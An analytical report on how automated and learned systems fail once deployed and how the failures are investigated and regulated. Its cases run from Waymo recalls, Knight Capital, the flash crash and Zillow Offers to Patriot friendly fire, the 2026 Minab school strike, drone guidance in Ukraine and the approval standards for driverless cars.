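Recall dates are a poor guide to how long repairs took. Waymo had finished updating its cars before it filed the recalls over school buses and hand signals, but it filed the flood recall and the second recall over closed lanes before it had a final repair. The dates of the original incidents and of the installations are a better guide.

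Restricting where the cars drive is much faster than rewriting software. Waymo imposed restrictions within a day for floods and for the freeway entries in May. But a partial restriction works only if the company can predict where the hazard will be. The cars still reached flooded streets in May and, if the recall report is right, closed lanes on 9 November. Taking the fleet off freeways altogether requires no such prediction, but it sends passengers on slower routes.

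### Rates and unreported failures

The size of a recall is a poor guide to how often the defect causes problems. In the filings on buses, freeways and floods, Waymo estimated that 100 per cent of the recalled vehicles had the defect, because they all ran the affected software. The increase in recalled vehicles from 3,067 in December 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026 therefore mostly reflects a larger fleet.

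These filings don't give the number of times the cars encountered each hazard, so nobody can calculate failure rates from them. NHTSA noted in late 2025 that Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week. At that pace, the 12 bus citations in seven weeks come to fewer than one per million miles. But most of those miles had no stopped school bus, so the failure rate per bus could still have been high. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall report doesn't give those figures.

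Regulators do not learn of every failure. Companies must report crashes, and in January 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry after Waymo reported that one of its cars had struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to less than 6. NHTSA's bus inquiry began with media reports, because those violations had caused no crash. The agency thought there had very likely been earlier cases it did not know about.

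School buses are also unusually well observed. Many carry cameras that record passing cars, and parents and drivers have good reason to complain. An illegal turn on an empty street is less likely to leave a record. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025), police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver, so they contacted the company. A fleet with few recalls may therefore be safer than Waymo's, or it may drive less, have fewer witnesses or have an operator that checks less carefully for mistakes.

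## Inquiries into failures of automated trading and pricing

The largest software failures at financial firms become public through enforcement orders, company accounts and lawsuits rather than recalls. The main purpose of these sources is rarely to explain how the software failed. Knight Capital, one of the best-documented cases, involved no learned model, but it shows how much damage an automated system can do before anyone stops it.

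### Knight Capital

In 2012, the American broker Knight Capital took part in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS program, ordinary software that followed rules written by programmers, split each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces Knight's failure back nine years. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

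In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After that, Power Peg would send orders without limit if anything switched it on.

On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders. Knight wrote new code for it and reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace the old code on all eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

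That morning, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth applied the flag's old meaning and started Power Peg. This resembles concept drift, although Knight itself had changed the flag's meaning.

SMARS generated about 4 million trades from 212 parent orders in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

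From about 8:01 am, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts. Senior staff then saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop new orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy.

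While looking for the cause, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers as well. Restoring the previous version is a common response to a faulty update, but Knight's previous version was safe only as long as no incoming order carried the flag. A developer who restores an older AI model takes a similar risk if its input data have changed since it was last in use.

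Knight had already had a smaller failure of this kind in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and generated quotes from them on Monday morning. The error cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised it for preventing only the exact problem that had just occurred. Waymo's first repairs similarly left other causes of the same behaviour in place. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

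### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, investigated the crash and reported the results in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Unlike Knight's failure, the crash did not require any program to malfunction.

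At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's algorithm, which followed a simple fixed rule rather than a learned model, aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

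The rule works if high volume means that many people want to buy. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts among themselves. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm tries to sell 1,800 in the next. If nervous traders push the volume up to 60,000, it tries to sell 5,400, even though the number of investors who want to keep the contracts has not grown. The algorithm's own sales can therefore set off trading that makes it sell faster.

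By 2:45 pm, the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. Some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds and seldom hold much for long. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines records of every trade in the contract on that day and the three days before. The high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could absorb only a small part of the sale. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

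At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were left, under 1 per cent of the number that morning. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, after which prices stabilised and began to recover. Individual shares kept falling for longer, partly because the earlier drop had triggered investors' standing orders to sell. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

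Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between price changes and high-frequency traders' buying and selling was the same during the crash as on the previous three days, while the relationship for slower intermediaries changed. A trading strategy can therefore behave as it does on ordinary days and still be part of a crash when the market around it changes. The researchers analysed the firms' trades and not their software, so they could not tell whether any of the firms used learned models.

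The cause of the crash is less clear than the regulators' emphasis on the mutual fund's algorithm suggests. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and mentioned bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers before the large sale. Five years later, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and alleged that these orders had contributed to the crash.

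Researchers have also disagreed about basic facts. The data company Nanex argued that the mutual fund never sent orders that would trade immediately at the prices on offer. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the fund's trades, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which do trade that way. Kirilenko and colleagues' results support the regulators' account, but the official report drew partly on an early version of their paper, so the two are not independent.

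### Zillow Offers

In 2018 Zillow, an American property website, launched Zillow Offers, which bought houses from their owners, repaired them and resold them. To price a house, Zillow started with the Zestimate, a learned model's estimate of the home's current value. A pricing expert adjusted the estimate, and other models forecast how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change before then. In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate itself as an initial offer in some markets and attributed the change to its progress in machine learning.

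The business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. Zillow had tested its forecasts on historical data and in simulations, and aimed to stay within 2 per cent of breaking even on each home. In the second quarter of 2021, it made 5.76 per cent per home before interest because prices rose faster than it had forecast. On its November earnings call, Zillow Group (2021) predicted a loss of 5 to 7 per cent for the fourth quarter.

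The housing market had cooled in between. According to Bank of America figures cited in Fortune (2021), sales of homes priced from $250,000 to $500,000 were 48 per cent higher in May 2021 than a year earlier. By the autumn, year-on-year growth had fallen to about 3 per cent. These figures count sales, not prices, and the May figure is probably high because lockdowns had depressed sales in May 2020. In June 2021, Zillow had updated the Zestimate to react faster to current trends. That would have helped while prices were accelerating, but a model that follows recent growth more closely can overshoot when growth slows.

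Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It reduced the recorded value of its houses by about $304 million, equivalent to about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter, because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. It closed Zillow Offers and announced plans to cut about a quarter of its workforce.

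Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. He told investors that Zillow could have treated the pandemic as a freak event, adjusted its models and carried on, but that it would be naive to expect no further surprises. Zillow Offers needed to grow to be consistently profitable, and at that size another forecasting failure could have endangered the whole company.

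A company that uses an unbiased pricing model can still overpay, because sellers are more likely to accept offers that are too high. Zillow bought from about 10 per cent of the serious sellers who asked for an offer. Suppose half its offers were 5 per cent too high and half were 5 per cent too low. If 15 per cent of owners accepted the high offers and 5 per cent accepted the low ones, Zillow would buy from 10 per cent of owners, but three-quarters of its purchases would be overpriced and it would overpay by 2.5 per cent on average. A test of the model on all homes would not detect this loss.

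*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, sets out the allegations of investors who sued Zillow and blame its managers. Zillow had missed its buying targets and, according to former employees, had underestimated how fast prices were rising. The investors allege that Zillow then started "Project Ketchup", which added an average of 4 to 8 per cent to the prices suggested by its algorithm and analysts. They also allege that Zillow cut spending on repairs, so contractors began refusing jobs and unsold houses piled up. The same court's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024) describes the price increases as up to 7 per cent.

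The judge had to treat these allegations as true when deciding whether the case could proceed. A trial is scheduled for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. If the allegations are true, the increases were about as large as the loss per home that Zillow expected in the fourth quarter. Managers could therefore have turned a roughly break-even business into one with heavy losses, even if the model made no further errors.

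However, the two explanations are compatible. Managers who had seen the model bid too low in the spring might have raised its prices to correct it, just before the market slowed. Records for each house would help separate the two effects:

$$\text{paid} - \text{resale} = (\text{paid} - \text{model's price}) + (\text{model's price} - \text{resale})$$

Suppose the model values a house at $300,000, managers raise the offer to $318,000 and the house resells for $290,000. Ignoring repairs and fees, the loss is $28,000, of which $18,000 comes from the managers' increase and $10,000 from the model's error. Even this division is debatable, because the owner might have refused $300,000. In that case, without the increase, Zillow would not have bought the house and would have lost nothing.

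### Credit and market models during Covid-19

Overriding a model can also be sensible. In spring 2020, US unemployment rose from 3.5 per cent to more than 14 per cent in two months. Many credit models predicted defaults partly from unemployment, based on records of earlier recessions in which the two had risen together. If such a model added half a point to its predicted default rate for each extra percentage point of unemployment, it would add 5.5 points for an 11-point rise, even if unemployment had never risen by more than 5 points in its training data.

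Defaults did not follow the old pattern, because governments supported incomes and lenders let many borrowers postpone payments. This was concept drift, since the same unemployment rate now came with far fewer defaults. Payment holidays also made credit records less informative, because a borrower who had stopped paying with the lender's permission could look the same as one who was paying on time.

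The European Central Bank and the Bank of England warned lenders in 2020 not to apply their loss models mechanically. Banks added manual adjustments, known as overlays, to the models' results. Some banks also told the Bank of England that their machine-learning models had become less accurate. The overlays weren't always right either, and several large banks set aside more money for bad loans in 2020 than they needed, then released part of it the following year.

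Banks use value-at-risk models to estimate a daily trading loss that they should exceed on only about 1 per cent of trading days, or two or three times a year. In March 2020, some banks exceeded it several times within weeks. Repeated breaches normally oblige a bank to hold more capital, but European and British supervisors temporarily relaxed this requirement. Many of these models base their estimates on price changes from recent years, so they underestimate losses after a calm period, whether or not they use machine learning.

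### Why causes are hard to establish

The official findings on Knight and the flash crash concern hand-written rules, and no court has decided why Zillow's purchases lost money. This is only weak evidence that learned models rarely cause large losses, because most such losses would not lead to an inquiry. Knight's trades visibly moved prices and broke a specific rule, and Zillow had to explain a large loss to its shareholders. By contrast, a private fund whose model slowly becomes less accurate may report only a poor year, and a bank can count losses from an outdated credit model in its total for bad loans without identifying their cause.

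The firm itself may not know. By Wang's estimate, one year's return in excess of the market has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Suppose a model used to earn an extra 5 per cent a year and now earns nothing extra. Dividing the standard error by the square root of the number of years gives the time needed to distinguish the two at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

$$\frac{5}{7/\sqrt{n}} = 1.96 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 7.5 \text{ years}$$

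By then, the firm will probably have replaced the model several times.

Outsiders also rarely know who placed which order. Kirilenko and colleagues could follow individual accounts only because the exchange gives the CFTC confidential records. Even with complete records, an investigator can't remove one algorithm and rerun the market to see whether prices would still have fallen, which researchers can do in simulations of herding.

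A learned model also makes it harder to define the error. The SEC could identify the server, the flag and the misplaced counter at Knight because programmers had specified what the software should do. An investigator can replay a frozen pricing model and confirm that it valued a house at $300,000. If the house sells for $290,000 four months later, the model may have been wrong, or it may have made a reasonable forecast before an unexpected fall in prices. The investigator cannot tell which from one sale and would need many forecasts from the same period. In a downturn, the errors in those forecasts are not independent, because a fall in the market affects every house at once.

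## Reports from military operations and exercises

Armed forces investigate their own failures but often keep the results secret, so journalists and unnamed officials provide much of the public evidence. An official inquiry is usually the best source, because investigators can examine wreckage and system records and question the crew. A named official's statement is weaker, though others can check it later and hold the official to it. Press reports based on unnamed sources are weaker still, unless reporters with separate sources agree. The table gives the best public source for each case.

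| Case | Best public source | Can outsiders calculate a failure rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missiles hit friendly aircraft, 2003 | Official inquiries in the UK and US | Yes, roughly |
| Outdated data behind a strike on an Iranian school, 2026 | Unnamed officials in several press reports, plus satellite images | No |
| The role of AI in that strike | Unnamed officials, who disagree | No |
| Learned guidance on drones in Ukraine | A named drone manufacturer | No |
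| Desert trials in California, 2026 | A press report that quotes a soldier | No |

### Patriot missiles in Iraq

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and a crew supervises the firing. In 2003 the software applied criteria that programmers had written, so its failure that year was not a failure of machine learning. That failure is still the best documented case of a fixed military classifier operating in conditions that didn't suit it.

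On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that the Patriot software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, as the jet began its descent. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

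The battery then sent the aircraft an electronic query known as "identification friend or foe", which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer because its equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded.

The battery had little contact with other units that might have recognised the Tornado. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore saw much less of the surrounding air traffic than a fully connected battery would have.

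The operators had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. FlightGlobal, citing a separate US Central Command report, adds that they were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. They followed the rules of engagement, but the inquiry criticised those rules as well.

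A Patriot unit later shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war. Nine were against real ballistic missiles, and the other two (18 per cent) were against friendly aircraft.

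The error rate was much lower as a share of all friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the Pentagon, so two errors come to about one in 20,000 flights. A Patriot force with that error rate facing 1,000 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly flights would be expected to hit only 0.05 friendly aircraft. In Iraq it faced nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights, so even this low error rate meant that nearly a fifth of all engagements were against friendly aircraft. This is label shift, because the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks, but almost everything in the sky over Iraq was friendly.

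The Army had some warning of these problems. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying objects. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the information did not reach crew training. Exercises had also shown that the identification equipment performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had tried hard to fix it. Crews had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing acknowledging that some of the skills crews needed to track air traffic had "atrophied".

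The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would help only if they also had better information. An operator with one minute, 50 tracks and no direct data link has little basis for overruling the software, and waiting longer could be fatal if a track is a real missile. The board therefore also called for better links between air-defence systems, safe return corridors for aircraft, and changes to displays and training.

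### Target selection in the Iran campaign

In its air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the US military used the Maven Smart System, a planning platform made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence records, so it is a broader system than the image recognisers whose accuracy fell in snow and in the Philippines. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the platform helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that AI helped his staff process large amounts of information but said that people made the final decisions about what to attack, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express).

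Accounts differ on what the AI did before that decision. War on the Rocks writes that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes Claude as ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes. These accounts may describe the same work, if "generating" a target meant selecting a site that was already in a military database.

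The pace of the strikes is better established. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and War on the Rocks, citing Pentagon data, reports 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. One thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but each could have received more attention than that because planners prepared many of them in advance and analysts can work in parallel. With 100 analysts working around the clock, each target could receive 2.4 hours of one analyst's time. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would leave the same analysts six minutes for each.

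### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts differ, and Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

The school building had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security reports that it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence was built and three public entrances opened. The school had a painted sports field and brightly coloured walls, and had had an online presence for years. Anyone with access to the satellite images can check most of these changes, so this part of the account does not depend on unnamed officials.

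The New York Times (2026) reported in March, citing people briefed on the preliminary investigation, that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a later Bloomberg investigation, explains that the error persisted because an analyst who noticed changes at the site in 2019 recorded them in a system separate from the main targeting database. The main database continued to list the site as a military facility.

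That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the database's automated replacement is years behind schedule, and that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

Commanders may also have had a direct warning. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a CNN report in which three unnamed sources said that the targeting systems had marked some Iranian records as outdated. The sources said senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway, and two said the commanders did so to save time. Officials cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* said that no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the school site.

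There is therefore good evidence that old data was used, although the US government has not officially acknowledged this. An unnamed official quoted by Egypt Independent said Central Command received the investigators' findings in April. In May, Cooper told lawmakers that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)). In October, officials still planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

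### Did AI choose the school?

No public evidence shows that an AI system picked the school by itself. Former military officials and other sources told Semafor that people were at fault because they had supplied Maven with stale data (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a less direct role for AI, saying that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence.

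Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports Palantir's reply that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Palantir also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its reply doesn't contradict the officials' account. Maven may have worked as its contract required while its users relied on it for a check it didn't perform, which would be a form of automation bias.

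The two explanations are compatible. An old record made the school look like a valid target, and misplaced trust in software may have removed a chance to catch the mistake. It is less clear whether the military would have caught it without AI. Zee News reports that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and slower work gives people more time to compare a record with recent images. But earlier reviews of the building, done without that time pressure, still left the record unchanged.

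Retraining a model would not have corrected this error, because the site had changed from a base to a school while the database entry stayed the same. Even a perfect ranking model will rank a school as a military facility if its only data on the building describes it as one. Checking the date of each record or comparing it with current maps might have worked better. Palantir added a tool of this kind after the strike, and a person familiar with it said it had already found some anomalies.

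AI can also introduce false information where the records contain none. According to a CNN report relayed by ČT24, an analyst's chatbot wrongly reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear-weapons material to Iran, and US officers called off an operation against the ship minutes before it began.

### Adaptation in Ukraine

The military's information in Iran was years old, whereas in Ukraine both sides deliberately make each other's information and equipment obsolete. Jamming is one of the main methods. A jammer sends out radio noise that drowns out the faint signals from navigation satellites, so a satellite-guided shell or bomb can no longer calculate its position accurately. The weapon may miss even if the target looks as expected. More training data would not fix this, because the failure is in radio reception.

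Jamming can also cut the link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last few hundred metres, where the drone flies low and close to the enemy's jammers. Manufacturers have responded with learned guidance. The pilot selects a target on the screen while the link still works, and an onboard vision model then tracks the target in the camera images and steers towards it without satellite signals or a radio link. Any comparison between learned guidance and guidance that relies on those signals has to separate their failures.

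Learned guidance fails when the target's appearance changes or the camera loses sight of it. Crews cover vehicles with nets, weld metal cages onto them or hide them in smoke. The best public figure is still an estimate from the drone maker Ihor Matviyuk, who told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets. He has a commercial interest, but the estimate is more credible because it reflects poorly on his own kind of product.

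Decoys cause the opposite error. If an area contains ten real guns and ten convincing dummies, a model that cannot tell them apart will send half of its drones at dummies. Destroying each gun takes twice as many drones, even though the model correctly recognises the shape of a gun every time. Russia also sends cheap decoy drones along with its attack drones so that defenders waste missiles and attention on them.

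Soldiers and manufacturers commonly say that an effective response to a new technique takes a few weeks to a few months. The range is wide partly because they count different kinds of response. A programmer can change a radio frequency or a software setting within days, while a new type of drone needs factories and trained pilots. In 2024, Russia began large-scale use of drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which jamming doesn't affect because the fibre carries the signal. Ukraine didn't field large numbers of its own until 2025.

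A simple model shows why the speed of updates matters so much. Suppose an updated system works for $A$ weeks before the enemy finds a countermeasure, and then fails for $R$ weeks until the next update. The share of time in which it works is

$$\frac{A}{A+R}$$

If the enemy needs six weeks to counter a system and the developer needs two to update it, the system works 75 per cent of the time. If testing and approval stretch the developer's time to 12 weeks, the share falls to 33 per cent. War on the Rocks reports that authorising software for a US government network can take 12 to 18 months. If every update needed a new 12-month authorisation, the system would work only about 10 per cent of the time. These figures exaggerate the loss because real countermeasures seldom disable a system completely, but a safety procedure designed for slow change can still leave soldiers with a system that no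 longer works.

Faster updates require data from the front. Drones record video of their missions, which engineers can sort, label and use to retrain a model. They can then send the retrained model to units as new software. Ukraine has large archives of such video, and in early 2026 its government's defence-technology programme, Brave1, began giving developers access to combat data in a secure environment. American developers may have less data. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts do not secure the rights to it.

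Combat video is also a biased sample. Jamming that cuts the link also stops the video, so missions in which the onboard model had to operate without the link may be the most poorly recorded. A recording that ends on impact may not show whether the target was a vehicle or a dummy. Engineers who label every completed attack as a success could train the next model to attack decoys. A second drone that films the result helps, but it costs extra and has to survive long enough to transmit the video.

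### Heat and wind in the Mojave

In July 2026, the US Army simulated combat for ten days at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert, in an exercise called Project Convergence. The Azerbaijani news site Minval summarises a Wall Street Journal account of what went wrong.

The temperature reached about 43 degrees Celsius. Servers overheated, and batteries ran down and would not recharge. Soldiers cooled antennas by wrapping them in T-shirts soaked in iced water. One sergeant said the heat forced him to cut short the flight of a drone made by the defence company Anduril. In strong wind, operators lost control of drones, which drifted behind rocky peaks and lost contact.

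These were mainly hardware failures, which retraining a model would not fix. Even a perfectly accurate vision model is useless if its server has shut down. The failures still matter to a study of fixed AI systems, because accuracy measured in an air-conditioned laboratory predicts performance in the field only if the computer, battery and radio all work there. The army could have foreseen these conditions, because the US has fought several wars in similar heat.

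The drones in the exercise were not fully autonomous, and AI did not help their operators fly them. To save power and avoid losing aircraft, soldiers used at most half of the maximum flight time, so watching one place continuously would take at least twice as many flights as the specifications suggest. AI tools did greatly speed up intelligence analysis and target selection. After Minab, that result is encouraging only if the exercise also checked whether the targets were correct, and the published summary does not mention accuracy.

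### Secrecy, missing totals and interested sources

Secrecy limits even the best of this evidence. The Defense Science Board published a short summary of its Patriot findings and classified the full report. Hawley had access to the Army's classified inquiries but could publish only fragments of them. No official findings on the school strike are public, so other armed forces with similar databases have to learn from newspaper accounts, which rarely include the technical detail needed to test for the same fault.

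The Patriot case is also unusual because the US published the number of friendly flights as well as the number of errors, so outsiders can calculate a rate. For Iran, one wrong target among the first day's 1,000 would be an error rate of 0.1 per cent, but that figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate, because nobody outside the military knows how many of the other 999 were also based on old records. Journalists investigated the school because many children died there and the missile fragments were identifiable. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse would probably have attracted no attention.

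The number of press reports can also overstate the evidence. Hindustan Times, Zee News, The Free Press Journal and several other outlets repeated the same Bloomberg investigation, so their reports add no further evidence. The finding that outdated data was used is much firmer, because The New York Times had reported it six months before Bloomberg and CNN had published its own account in July. The claim that staff relied too heavily on Maven comes mainly from Bloomberg's sources.

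Nearly everyone who has spoken about the strike has an interest in how others explain it. Palantir benefits if the fault lies in the data, commanders benefit if it lies in the software, and Iran's government benefits if the strike looks deliberate. Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. Officials in the Pentagon's own investigation had little to gain for their institution by describing its failures. They may still have wanted to protect their own offices, but readers cannot judge that without knowing who they are.

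## What regulators and armed forces require

Carmakers and banks answer to outside regulators, while armed forces mostly write their own rules for AI and check their own compliance. A carmaker that breaks a vehicle regulation can lose its approval, but a US bank can depart from its regulators' guidance on models without breaking any rule. The table shows the usual arrangement in each sector, though countries differ, especially in driving.

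| | Driving | Finance | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the permitted conditions? | The manufacturer proposes them; some authorities must approve them | The bank or trading firm | The armed forces, and the commander in each operation |
| What evidence is needed before use? | From the maker's own certification (US) to audits, tests and a safety case (UN rules) | Validation for bank models; tests of market behaviour for trading algorithms in Europe | Realistic tests, a legal review and, for some autonomous weapons, senior approval |
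| What must the user monitor? | Crashes; under the UN rules, also performance in service | Predictions against outcomes in banks; orders and positions in trading | Performance in service, in less detail and mostly in secret |
| What change triggers fresh approval? | Changes to approved functions or a wider operating domain; none under US federal law | Whatever the bank's policy specifies; a substantial update to a European trading algorithm needs new tests | Changes to the software or its behaviour need new tests, and large ones may need senior approval |
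| Who can stop the system? | The operator, the road-safety regulator or the authority that issued the permit | The firm, its supervisor or, in trading, the exchange | The operator or commander; no outside regulator |

### Engineering standards for cars

ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The Waymo car's sensors and computers were working when it stopped obeying a police officer whom traffic had hidden from view. An older standard, ISO 26262, does not cover such cases because it deals with faults such as a failed sensor or a software malfunction.

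A developer who follows ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The developer makes the car acceptably safe in known hazardous situations and searches for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. The search is never complete, so the developer also watches for new hazards after release. This monitoring matters for a fixed model because a situation can change category while the car stays the same. For example, a crossing known to be safe can become an unknown hazard when electric scooters arrive.

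UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories, calls for a safety case in which the developer states each safety claim, gives evidence for it and chooses indicators that would show during service if the claim is false. Suppose a company claims, after 3,000 test encounters without a violation, that its cars illegally pass at most 1 in 1,000 stopped school buses. If the cars then meet 10,000 stopped buses and illegally pass 30, the rate is three times that limit. The company has to correct the cars or the claim, even if nobody has been hurt. UL 4600 sets no performance threshold, so its effectiveness depends heavily on whether the company chooses indicators that could show its claims to be false.

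The newest of these documents, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), deals with the learned component itself. It calls for the developer to state what the model must be able to do, which conditions the training and test data must represent, and how the developer knows that the data do so. For a pedestrian detector, the developer might specify how many images must show dusk, rain or people in wheelchairs. The document also covers monitoring in use and retraining. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard and may later replace.

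All three leave the developer to decide how much evidence is enough. None is law by itself, but a regulator or customer can require a company to follow them.

### Who approves a driverless car

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, manufacturers will have to provide evidence that a system "poses no unreasonable risk", have their safety management audited, record safety data and monitor performance continuously. Their test methods must meet credibility criteria, and WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) explains that these also cover simulators.

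The forum placed identical rules under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The US, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition and lets each country decide whether to write the rules into national law. Mutual recognition makes the stated operating domain especially important, because an approval based on tests in one country is good evidence of safety in another only if the conditions are similar. SparseDrive's collision rate, for example, was far higher in Singapore than in Boston.

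Reports differ on when the rules take effect. The Korea Herald quotes a UN official who expects January 2027, while WAM gave roughly one month from adoption. The January date matches the six months that governments have to object, counted from 30 July. The shorter period may refer to the notice sent to governments. The rules exclude driver-assistance systems, so they would not cover Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving.

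US federal law deals with unsafe driving software mainly after it is in use. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which cover very little of how driving software should behave, and NHTSA does not approve the software before sale. A manufacturer must report a safety defect within five working days of deciding that one exists, and NHTSA can also order a recall. The company can install a repair without NHTSA's prior approval, so it has to judge for itself whether an update covers every cause of the problem. Waymo's recurring problems with school buses and closed lanes show how hard that is to judge.

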